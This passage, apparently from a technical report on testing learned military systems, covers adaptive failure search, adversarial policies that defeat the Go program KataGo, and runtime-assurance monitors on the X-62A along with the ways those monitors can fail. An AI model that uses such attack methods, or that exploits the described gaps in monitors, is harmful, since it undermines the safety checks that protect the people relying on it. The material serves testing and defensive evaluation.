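The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University built a search tool of this kind, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, for military test ranges with Pentagon funding. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version. The tool searches for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. In one example, a small shift in an obstacle's position determines whether an underwater vehicle collides with it or avoids it and turns for home.

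The tool's developers were more interested in pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes than in the worst conditions, because an engineer can compare the two scenarios and see what made the difference. They reasoned that engineers learn little from a test if the vehicle is almost certain to succeed or fail.

As in the steps above, the tester lists the factors and the scores, and a computing cluster runs the simulations in batches. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) presents the rules for choosing the next batch, and the lead researcher's dissertation covers the same work in more detail. One rule multiplies the steepness of a Gaussian process's prediction by the prediction's uncertainty. Gaussian processes become slow with many runs, so a second, simpler rule finds the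 tested conditions nearest each candidate condition and multiplies the variance of their scores by their average distance from it. A final step groups the results by outcome and lists the closest pairs of runs with different outcomes.

If every run in the first set succeeds, the variance is zero everywhere, and the second rule gives no basis for choosing one condition over another. A tester who uses this rule therefore needs a large and varied first set, or some runs chosen without it.

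### Search compared with random testing

Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), compares these rules with an evenly spread set of runs on artificial functions whose boundaries are known. With two factors, the simpler rule needed 500 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries, and the evenly spread set needed 1,100. With three factors, they needed 12,100 and 26,200 runs, respectively.

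Search roughly halved the number of runs in both cases, but adding one factor multiplied that number by more than 20. Mullins and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that search does not solve this problem, although it still did better than an evenly spread set of runs.

Finding a single failure is a different task, and the savings in test runs can be much larger. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested control networks in two simulations. One network drove a car around tracks of varying shape and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing from varying starting postures and failed if the body fell. They trained a separate network to predict, from the track or the posture, how likely the control network was to fail. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until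 the control network failed.

| Goal | Runs without search | Runs with search |
|---|---|---|
| Cover 90% of the boundaries, two factors | 1,100 | 500 |
| Cover 90% of the boundaries, three factors | 26,200 | 12,100 |
| First crash of the simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| First fall of the simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

*(The last two rows are medians over five networks, and their runs without search used random conditions.)*

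The search found failures in far fewer runs than random testing did for all five networks in each simulation. It needed between 3 and 11 runs to make a car crash, while random testing needed between 200 and 2,700. For the median humanoid network, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall, more than the 300,000 runs the developers used to train it. Someone who did only a third as many random runs could easily conclude that it never falls.

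These figures don't include the work of getting training data for the predictor. Failures of a finished network are too rare to train on, so Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier stages of training, when the networks failed more often. They already had those records, but a military tester would have to get them from the contractor, or at least get some earlier versions of the network to test. The approach also assumes that the earlier versions fail in ways related to those of the final one. If the last stage of training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will direct the tester to the wrong conditions.

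Later comparisons in driving simulators also favour search. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, search guided by scores designed for road intersections produced more varied and safety-relevant tests than random testing did. In another, a program called AV-Fuzzer altered the movements of surrounding traffic and uncovered a broader range of serious violations than random changes did. The review doesn't give the number of trials, so it is evidence that search did better but not of how much better.

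None of these experiments involved a network that recognises military vehicles. The underwater vehicle's software followed written rules, and its developers made it imperfect so that there would be boundaries to find. The networks in the driving and humanoid experiments chose actions. The test conditions were track shapes and postures, which are much simpler to describe than a landscape seen from the air.

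### Where the classical assumptions come back

Adaptive search doesn't require the tester to choose an equation with main effects and interactions, or to assume a straight line between 1 km and 3 km. But its surrogate model makes assumptions too, and designed experiments make some of the same ones.

The length scale is an assumption about smoothness. Suppose another recogniser fails only between 50° and 55°, and tests every 15° from 0° to 90° all give 90%. With a length scale of 15°, the Gaussian process predicts 90% at 52.5° with an uncertainty of less than 2 points, but the true rate is 20%. With a length scale of 5°, the prediction is the same but the uncertainty is about 18 points, so the search would still test there.

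| Length scale | Prediction at 52.5° | Uncertainty | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 90% | Less than 2 points | 20% |
| 5° | 90% | About 18 points | 20% |

The tester can't determine the right length scale from the results. Software usually chooses the one that best fits the runs so far, and seven identical results fit a very smooth response best. The model's uncertainty is therefore lowest when the first set has missed the failure completely. Testers can guard against this by fixing a short length scale in advance, based on sweeps and close pairs of runs, but they then need many more runs. A single length scale also poorly describes a recogniser whose output changes slowly over most angles and abruptly near a few. The 2017 paper by Mullins and colleagues left models that allow for such variation to later research.

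A guided search also relies on scores falling gradually near a failure. If the recogniser's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.6 as the angle nears 40°, the falling scores guide the search towards the failure. If the score stays at 0.9 up to 40° and then collapses, nearby runs give no clue, and the search can find the failure only by happening to test that condition. If such a failure occupies one in 10,000 of the possible conditions, random testing would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it, and a guided search would have no advantage.

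Such abrupt failures are plausible for networks, because one-pixel shifts flipped labels in Azulay and Weiss's experiments. The scores changed much less in those experiments, which is a reason to guide the search by scores.

Effect sparsity also matters when a search covers many factors. Mullins took a function of three factors, added as many as ten more that had no effect, and gave each method 10,000 runs. The plain search lost about 90% of its precision and did about as well as an evenly spread set of test points, because distances in the irrelevant factors outweighed distances in the ones that mattered. A modified search lost only about 15% by first estimating how much each factor influenced the results and then shrinking the ranges of the unimportant ones. This works if most factors don't matter, but a factor that matters only in one rare combination will look unimportant in the early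 runs, and the search will stop exploring it carefully.

The modified search had only a modest advantage with 18 real factors. Mullins ran about 850,000 valid simulations of the underwater vehicle in an evenly spread design and about 883,000 with the modified search. The search sampled rare outcomes more often, but it reduced the average distance between neighbouring runs with different outcomes by only about 10%.

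Random variation between runs is another difficulty, because the original tool assumed that the same scenario always gives the same result. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) added errors in navigation and ocean currents. Search gradually lost its advantage as the uncertain zones around the boundaries widened, and once the zones overlapped, it did no better than an evenly spread set of tests. Continuous measures, such as the distance to a waypoint, were much less affected than pass-or-fail results. For the drone, this again favours the recogniser's score or a detection rate averaged over repeated simulated passes.

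### What the simulator leaves out

All of these results describe performance in a simulator, so the simulator has to reproduce whatever the network responds to. That means distances, currents and battery drain for a vehicle that avoids obstacles with sonar, and images for a recogniser, although nobody has a full list of the image features a network uses. If simulated scrub repeats the same few textures, the recogniser may fail on a texture that exists only in the simulator. It may also do well because simulated vehicles have cleaner edges than real ones, and the search will then miss a real failure.

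A tester can check this before searching. If the drone has already flown the 16-run plan, the tester can simulate the same 16 conditions and compare the results. Even if the average detection rates agree, the simulator is missing something that the network responds to if the real rate falls by 20 points in scrub and the simulated rate does not.

Another option is to compare results from two simulators. Mullins describes research based on the idea that a controller that fails when the simulator changes will also fail in reality, but notes that a second simulator would double the cost of connecting the software. Two simulators can also share a flaw, for example if both use the same library of vehicle models.

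### A search that ended in the water

The APL team took its tool to a Navy test range at Keyport, Washington, in November 2017, after using simulation to choose a few live trials. About 123,000 simulated missions had finished successfully, most of them chosen by search. The team could make at most 24 runs in the water, so it selected five pairs of scenarios. The simulated vehicle had behaved differently in the two scenarios of each pair, for example abandoning a waypoint in one and trying to reach it in the other.

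The team then ran 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario in simulation and found that many were closer to a boundary than the first search had suggested. Some were also close to boundaries it had missed. For two pairs, the team prepared spare versions that were further apart, in case the real vehicle behaved a little differently than in simulation.

The vehicle behaved differently on the water than in simulation, as though it had started with more battery charge and had later deadlines. The simulated tides had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's simulated speed didn't match its real speed. Mullins reported that two pairs of scenarios closely matched the simulation, although bad weather allowed only one run of each scenario in one of those pairs. A third pair showed the expected difference, but the rest of the vehicle's route changed. In the other two pairs,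 both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the starting charge or the time allowed for sending data.

Mullins considered the trial a success because the vehicle showed every behaviour that the team had set out to test. However, the simulation did not predict exactly where one behaviour gave way to another. A drone tester who finds a simulated failure at 40° to 50° should therefore fly a slightly wider range of angles, perhaps 30° to 60°, before concluding that the failure isn't real. Flying only at 45° could miss a failure that occurs at 52° on the real drone.

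Testers can also mix real and simulated elements in the same run. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook includes live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Mullins describes a system for drones that adds simulated obstacles and weather to a real flight, while a separate program takes over if the aircraft is about to do something unsafe. Testers can then fly more combinations of conditions at less risk. The method is less useful for testing a recogniser, because a simulated tank inserted into real video may look wrong in ways that affect the network but that people don't notice.

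### Correcting an average with a few flights

Simulation can also make a small number of flights more precise. The tester simulates thousands of conditions from the expected mix and takes the average. The tester then flies a few conditions drawn at random from the same mix, simulates those as well, and uses the differences to correct the average:

estimate = simulated average + average of (live result − simulated result)

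Suppose the simulated average is 84%, and 16 real flights average 6 points lower than simulated passes in the same conditions, so the corrected estimate is 78%. If the true rate varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and nuisance variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate from the 16 flights alone would have a standard error of 5.6 points. If the simulator predicts the differences between conditions to within about 5 points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. Without the simulator, it would take 64 flights to do as well.

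This works only as well as the simulator predicts which conditions are harder. If its results vary as much as the real ones but are uncorrelated with them, the standard error rises to 7.5 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. A constant error in the simulator does no harm, because the flights remove it. The correction applies only to averages, so a failure that the simulator misses and that does not occur in any of the 16 flights stays hidden.

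### Turning found failures into a failure rate

As with any red-teaming, the share of a search's runs that fail is not the failure rate in the field. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each run by how often soldiers will meet its conditions, compared with how often the tester tried them:

weight = (share of field conditions) / (share of test runs)

Suppose partly hidden vehicles in scrub make up 5% of what the drone will see, but earlier search results persuade the tester to give them half of 60 new runs. The recogniser fails in 12 of those 30 runs and in none of the other 30. The raw failure rate is 12/60, or 20%. The weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for hidden vehicles in scrub and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for everything else, so the corrected estimate is

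(12 × 0.1 + 0 × 1.9) / 60 = 2%

The correction makes the estimate right on average but not necessarily precise, because a single failure in conditions predicted to be safe can change it substantially. If one of the other 30 runs had failed, it would have counted as 1.9 failures instead of 0.1, and the estimate would have jumped to about 5.2%. Even with no failures in those 30 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 9.5% of the other conditions fail.

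Uesato and colleagues calculated that the estimate varies least when the tester tries each condition in proportion to its frequency in the field multiplied by the square root of its probability of failure. If vehicles hidden in scrub make up about 5% of field encounters and fail 40% of the time, and everything else fails 1% of the time, a quarter of the runs should go to hidden vehicles. The tester doesn't know these probabilities but can use rough predictions. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every condition that could fail has some chance of being selected.

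The raw results of most searches do not meet this last requirement. If a search always runs the condition with the highest predicted risk, the other conditions have no chance of being tested, and weighting cannot correct for that. The tester should use the search to learn where failures are likely, then draw a fresh set of runs at random with known probabilities. Calculating the weights also requires knowing the field conditions, which is difficult when an enemy chooses some of them.

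### When to stop

It is better to write down a stopping rule before the search begins, such as ending after 1,000 consecutive simulated runs with no new kind of failure. Stopping at the first failure shows little more than that the recogniser can fail, and stopping when the budget runs out doesn't show whether the search was likely to succeed. The surrogate model's uncertainty is a poor basis for deciding when to stop because it depends on the length scale.

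Planting failures in the simulation tests the search more directly. Before the search, a colleague picks ten small regions of conditions at random and alters the simulation so that the recogniser misses every vehicle in them. The tester then runs the search as usual, without knowing where the regions are. If the search finds all ten, the tester can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of failures of that size and kind. If it finds only four, it is too weak for failures of that kind. Some of the planted failures should have gradual edges and others abrupt ones, because the search may find those with gradual edges and miss the rest.

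### Reporting a search that found nothing

A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a paper on searching simulations for failures, describes sampling methods as giving up completeness so they can handle larger systems. Formal methods can prove that a model never violates a requirement, but they are hard to apply to large and complex systems.

The tester should report the factors and their ranges, the version of the network, the number of runs, the length scale, the lowest score found, and which planted failures the search found, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was. A fair summary might read: "In 5,000 simulated passes, no condition gave a detection rate below 50%. The search found nine of ten planted failures that were 10° wide, and two of ten that were 2° wide." Commanders can see from this summary that narrow failures remain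 possible, which they could not learn from a statement that "the recogniser passed adversarial testing".

After the search, the tester can use a batch of random runs to bound how often failures occur. If 3,000 simulated passes drawn from the expected mix include no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such passes fail in the simulator. Twenty clean flights drawn the same way give a bound of only about 14%, but that bound applies to the real drone. The test report should give the two figures separately.

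If the contractor retrains the network, the tester has to repeat the search rather than just rerun the old failures, even though rerunning them takes only minutes. In the humanoid experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried something similar to rerunning old failures. They reran the starting postures that had caused falls during training, most recent first, and needed a median of 10,000 runs to produce a fall. That was about a tenth as many as random testing needed, but about 300 times as many as the search needed.

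## Testing networks that control vehicles and weapons

If the drone's recogniser misses a vehicle in one frame, the error does not affect the next frame. A control network's outputs, by contrast, move the vehicle it controls, so they change what the vehicle's sensors measure next. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives the usual description of this loop. A *policy* is a function that takes the current state, such as position, heading and speed, and returns an action. The state and the action together determine the next state, usually with some randomness, and the policy then acts on that state. Developers often produce policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, mostly in a simulator, and training favours the ones that lead to a higher numerical reward.

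A tester can mark a recogniser's labels right or wrong, but can't do the same for a single steering command, because how good the command is depends on everything that follows. The Department of Defense noted in its February 2025 guidebook that reinforcement learning has no generic performance measure beyond "success rate", and that other measures depend on the mission.

### Levels that don't stay where the tester set them

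Suppose a network flies an unmanned aircraft towards a target. The test plan can set only the starting conditions, say 3 km from the target at 200 m/s. Ten seconds later the aircraft may be at 1.5 km and 150 m/s because the network slowed down, and it may act differently in the next run.

Analysing the results by the conditions that occurred during the run can mislead a tester, because the network controls some of those conditions. If the network slows down whenever the approach is difficult, the slow runs will include most of the difficult ones, and low speed will appear to cause failures. The factors in the experiment should therefore be the starting conditions and those that the network can't change, such as wind, light and payload, and speed during the run should be treated as a response.

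Feedback can also magnify small differences. Suppose a network steers a ground vehicle and corrects its course ten times a second, and two runs start 1 cm apart. If each correction multiplies the gap between the two paths by g, then after n corrections the gap is

gap = 1 cm × gⁿ

| Value of g | Gap after 1 second | Gap after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 cm | 0.005 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
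| 1.1 | 2.6 cm | 117 cm |

A good controller keeps g below 1 most of the time, because steering corrections are meant to cancel errors. Feedback can therefore make a controller easier to test than a recogniser on a plain stretch of road. But g may rise above 1 in a few places, such as just before an obstacle that the vehicle could pass on either side. A gust or a slightly different camera image can then determine which side it takes.

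### Repeats and responses

Suppose the tester repeats the obstacle run twelve times. The vehicle passes 2 m to the left in six runs and 2 m to the right in the other six. Its average position is the middle of the obstacle, where it never went, and the standard deviation of about 2 m doesn't describe the spread within either group. More repeats would make the average more precise but not more useful.

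The smallest distance between the vehicle and the obstacle is a better response variable. It is about 2 m in every run, and it falls gradually if the vehicle starts cutting corners. The tester can record which side the vehicle passes on as a separate binary result, and should look at the individual runs before averaging.

Commanders care most about whether the whole mission succeeds, but measuring effects on that response precisely takes many missions. If 80% of missions succeed, the result of a single mission has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. By the formula 2s/√N, a main effect estimated from 16 missions has a standard error of 20 points. Reducing that to 5 points, the precision that the drone test got from 16 detection rates, would take 256 missions. Testers can avoid most of those missions by also recording continuous measures, such as the smallest clearance or the fuel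 left at the end.

### When a mission average is smooth enough

A designed experiment can still work if the tester treats each mission as one run and doesn't try to explain what happens during it. However complicated the mission, its outcome depends only on the starting conditions and on nuisance variation, such as gusts. The earlier limit on how fast an average can change, which depends on how much conditions vary around the plan, therefore applies to starting conditions too. If starting positions scatter around the planned one with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 90% of missions succeed from one planned position, then at least 61% will succeed from a planned position half a metre away.

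As before, the scatter and the disturbances have to be alike at both positions, and the limit does not cover a change of category, such as a different type of opponent. An opponent who seeks out the network's failures can also make the average misleading.

### A Go program that loses to weak players

The clearest evidence about such opponents comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo is a Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. It learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human.

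Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

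Amateurs could beat the attacking program that defeated KataGo. A tester might make the opponent's skill a factor, with professionals at the high level and amateurs at the low one, and assume that KataGo's results would worsen as skill increased. KataGo would win at both levels, and the fitted equation would predict that it beats every weaker opponent. That prediction would be wrong for the attacking program, because a scale of skill cannot represent the weakness it exploited.

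KataGo's weakness to the ring attack has proved difficult to remove. Wang and colleagues' attacking program first induced KataGo to end the game too soon. When they blocked that trick and trained the program against the repaired version, it learned the ring attack. KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the retrained versions and two further defences: nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other, and a new program built on a different kind of network. None of the defences withstood newly trained attackers.

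| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped. Attackers won less often against versions that searched more, and after each round KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already played. But the attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing spent on the defended version, and its method was another form of the ring attack, which people find easy to understand and defend against. A tester who reran only the old attacks after each update would have seen steady improvement and concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

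The attackers who beat the Go program KataGo could run its network as often as they liked. An enemy may be unable to do this with a weapon's network unless it captures the weapon. Keeping the network secret gives only partial protection, though, because the original attack also worked against other Go programs without further training, and human experts could carry it out themselves. Go has no wind or sensor noise, and the attackers could place their stones exactly. An enemy pilot has less control, so a weakness that requires precise positions may be harder to exploit in the air.

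### How testers flew learned controllers on a fighter

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and since an upgrade in 2022 they can also run AI agents that fly it. In December 2022 a Pentagon team made 12 test flights with such agents in 16 days, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

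Some of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a dogfighting programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. According to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, testers fitted many test points into each flight and varied the starting conditions. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so mistakes did little harm. The agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, which the programme manager considered normal.

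Edwards Air Force Base reported that the team later flew against live opponents, starting with defensive manoeuvres and then moving on to offensive, nose-to-nose ones. The X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

Working up from easy to hard runs is sensible for safety, but it conflicts with statisticians' advice to fly runs in random order. The hard runs come last, so the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effect of anything that changes over time. The team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. If the agents did better in the later flights, the cause could be new software or a more experienced crew. Testers can repeat early runs at the end, as is usual, and can also freeze the software for a block of flights and randomise the order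 of the runs within each level of difficulty.

The X-62A's safety system dates from the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried AI agents. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The USAF Test Pilot School's chief test pilot said that, as a result, every AI test had carried no more risk than ordinary F-16 flying. Safety pilots could also disconnect the agents, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

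That is good evidence that the pilots thought the flying was safe, but it isn't a count of automatic trips, which don't depend on the pilot. Trips matter for the analysis because they end runs early. Suppose an agent flies 20 engagements, four end in trips, and the agent wins 14 of the other 16. Its win rate is 88% if the four unfinished runs are left out and 70% if they count as losses. Trips are most likely in the hardest conditions, so leaving out unfinished runs can also hide the effect of those conditions. The tester should decide before the first flight how to score these runs.

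The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) covers software for dodging missiles, again with test pilots who could disengage it. In April 2026, an agent used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to intercept a live T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* repeats the figure. Earlier agents had worked from simulated target data, so these flights added real sensor errors to the tests.

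If the 27 intercepts were 27 successes in 27 independent attempts at randomly chosen conditions, a tester could be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 10.5% of the time. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the crew and the software version. If only the eight flights count as independent, the bound rises to 31%. Neither bound would apply against an opponent who is trying to escape or to exploit a weakness.

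### Runtime assurance, step by step

The safety trips are an example of *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook described runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. For a network that flies an aircraft above a minimum height, the steps are as follows.

1. The network reads the sensors and proposes an action.
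2. The monitor calculates what would happen if the backup took over now. For example, it predicts how much height the aircraft would lose before it could level out.
3. If the aircraft would stay above the minimum height with some margin, the switch lets the network's action through.
4. If not, the switch passes control to the backup, which levels the wings and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is safe again, the switch may return control to the network.

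F-16s already carry a system like this for human pilots. When it predicts a collision with the ground, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up.

Runtime assurance can make classical testing usable again because the guard (the monitor, switch and backup together) doesn't have to handle everything that affects the network. An odd texture, an unfamiliar opponent or a rare combination of conditions may lead the network into a dive, but the guard only has to account for the aircraft's speed, dive angle, height and a few other physical quantities. Engineers know which quantities matter, can measure them with instruments and can predict their effects from mechanics.

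### An aircraft in a dive

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 m/s, at an angle of 30° below the horizon, when the guard takes over and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a simplified equation for how fast the nose comes up when the wings are level:

rate of turn = (g / v) × (n − cos θ)

where v is the speed, n is the load in multiples of g, and θ is the angle of the flight path to the horizon. At shallow angles cos θ is close to 1, so one of the five g's goes to holding the aircraft up and the other four bend its path. The path is then nearly a circle with a radius of

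v² / (4g) = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,019 m

On the way from a 30° dive to level flight, the aircraft loses

1,019 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

Using the exact cos θ gives 134 m, so the shortcut is slightly conservative. If it takes half a second for the monitor to react and the pull to begin, the aircraft descends another 200 × sin 30° × 0.5 = 50 m. The guard therefore has to act at least 187 m above the minimum height, plus a margin.

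Each part of this calculation can be wrong. If the aircraft can pull only 4 g because it is heavy or the air is thin, the pull-up takes 182 m instead of 137 m. The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant and that the full load arrives at once, but the load builds up over a fraction of a second.

An eight-run experiment, with three factors at two levels each, can check the formula. The expected height losses, including the half-second delay, are as follows.

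| Speed | Dive angle | Loss at 3 g | Loss at 5 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m/s | 15° | 59 m | 39 m |
| 150 m/s | 45° | 389 m | 221 m |
| 250 m/s | 15° | 141 m | 87 m |
| 250 m/s | 45° | 1,021 m | 555 m |

The response is smooth, but it isn't a straight line. The eight losses average 314 m, while the formula gives 232 m at the midpoint (200 m/s, 30° and 4 g). An equation with main effects and interactions would be 82 m off there, and a centre point would reveal the error. The tester can do better by fitting the physical formula itself:

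height lost = a × v²(1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1)g) + t × v sin θ

Here t is the total delay, and a should be close to 1 if the pull-up works as expected. Eight runs are plenty to estimate two unknowns and test for lack of fit. If the results are normally distributed around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 10 m, about one recovery in 1,000 will lose over 31 m more altitude than predicted. Eight runs can't show whether the normal distribution holds for such rare cases, so the tester needs a larger margin or many simulated recoveries.

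Testers can fly these runs safely by setting an imaginary floor at high altitude. The thinner air there gives the wings less lift at the same speed, so testers have to correct the results for altitude before applying them near the ground.

### What happened when pilots attacked the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested a more elaborate guard on the X-62A in September 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot, rather than an AI agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

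Their guard blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

To set λ, a computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over and finds the smallest margin to any limit along it. λ is close to 0 when that margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. For example, if the pilot asks for 0 g, the backup would command 2 g, and λ is 0.75, then the aircraft receives a 1.5 g command. The backup was a level 180° turn, which keeps the aircraft away from a height limit and a *geofence*, the boundary of the permitted airspace.

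The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross the geofence, even when the pilot tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds. But it went outside the load limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The guard had kept its commands within those limits, but the real aircraft's response overshot them, an effect the simplified equations leave out. Mathematical guarantees of this kind apply to the equations, so a flight test has to measure how far the aircraft's behavior differs from them.

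When the pilot kept pushing against the height limits, the aircraft bobbed as control switched back and forth between the pilot and the guard. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The guard didn't control speed, and the pull-up formula treats it as constant.

These flights are good evidence that such a guard can work on a real fighter, but they don't show how it performs with a learned controller, which might approach the limits in ways no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a guard over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School took a step towards combining the two. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), it tested safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles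 within user-set limits.

### What testers then have to check

A network with a guard still needs testing, because the network still determines how often the mission succeeds. In February 2025 the Department of Defense warned that runtime assurance can make it harder to diagnose poor performance and verify worst cases, since the parts can fail in combination. It listed six things testers need to verify. The right-hand column gives a possible way to check each one for the diving aircraft.

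| What testers must verify | A possible check |
|---|---|
| The monitor recognises in real time when the network is undependable | Count late and needless takeovers, including some with faulty height readings |
| Switching to the backup and back is quick and reliable | Time it in every run, since each extra 0.1 second costs 10 m |
| The backup does its job in the cases where it takes over | Fly the eight-run design, then add the steepest and most banked dives that the network produces |
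| The parts don't interact in harmful ways | Let the network push against the floor for several minutes and look for oscillation |
| If a person is the backup, that person can respond in time | Hand over without warning, since two seconds of surprise cost 200 m |
| The whole system has enough power and cooling | Run everything at full load on the aircraft's own computers |

The third check connects the guard to the network. Handovers may begin with the aircraft rolled on its side or already pitching down. The eight runs don't include these conditions, and each one adds a factor to the test. The X-62A's 200 limits show how quickly the list can grow. Testers can use an adaptive search in simulation to look for the handovers that lose the most height, then fly a few of them.

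Safety analysts can also narrow the testing problem by restricting the flights. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers a planned test of a neural network flying in formation with another aircraft, overseen by a run time guard and a human safety pilot. The plan allowed only daylight flights in two-aircraft formations, with no hostile action, and required every scenario to be simulated first. Results from such a test apply only under those conditions.

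### Where a guard can't help

A guard needs a limit that instruments can measure, such as height, distance or load. Even for these limits, the Department of Defense called it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary in several dimensions and check it in real time.

When a network misidentifies a target, the monitor may have no such limit to check. If the network labels a bus as a missile launcher, the aircraft's speed, height and position can all be normal. To catch the error, the monitor would have to recognise the bus, which is the task the network failed. The February guidebook suggests other checks, such as whether the input lies outside the training data or whether a tiny change to it would alter the output. These may catch some errors, but they are hard to do reliably for images. The monitor also cannot rely on the network's own confidence, since the Air Force's missile recogniser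 had very high confidence while being mostly wrong.

Physical and procedural limits can still reduce the harm. A geofence can prevent a weapon from firing outside a certain area, and a rule can require a person to approve each target. But the geofence doesn't prevent the weapon from firing at a bus inside that area, and the person is a backup whose attention and response time also need testing.

A guard can also fail if it shares the network's weaknesses. A strange camera image won't affect a monitor that gets the height from a radar altimeter, but it might fool both networks if the monitor gets the height from a second neural network that uses the same camera. An enemy who knows the rules of a collision guard could also fly at the aircraft to trigger an avoidance turn. The guard would then work as designed while the mission failed, so testers should report how often the guard took over as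 well as whether it prevented accidents.

### Proving things about the network itself

In formal verification, the tester tries to replace test runs with a proof. The tester states a property, such as "for every input within these ranges, the network never advises a left turn", and a program proves it, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex*, one of the first substantial examples of formally verifying neural networks. They studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which engineers had compressed from a very large table into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and chooses among five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each has 300 units that calculate max(0, x), where x is a weighted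 sum of the unit's inputs.

A ReLU unit is either off, when its input x is negative, or passes x on unchanged. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, far too many to list, so the program written by Katz and colleagues postpones each choice and rules out most of the patterns along the way. They used it to prove, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found an input that violated another desired property, and on a few properties the program ran out of time.

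Newer tools mostly calculate bounds for a whole range of inputs at once. Take a toy network with the output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

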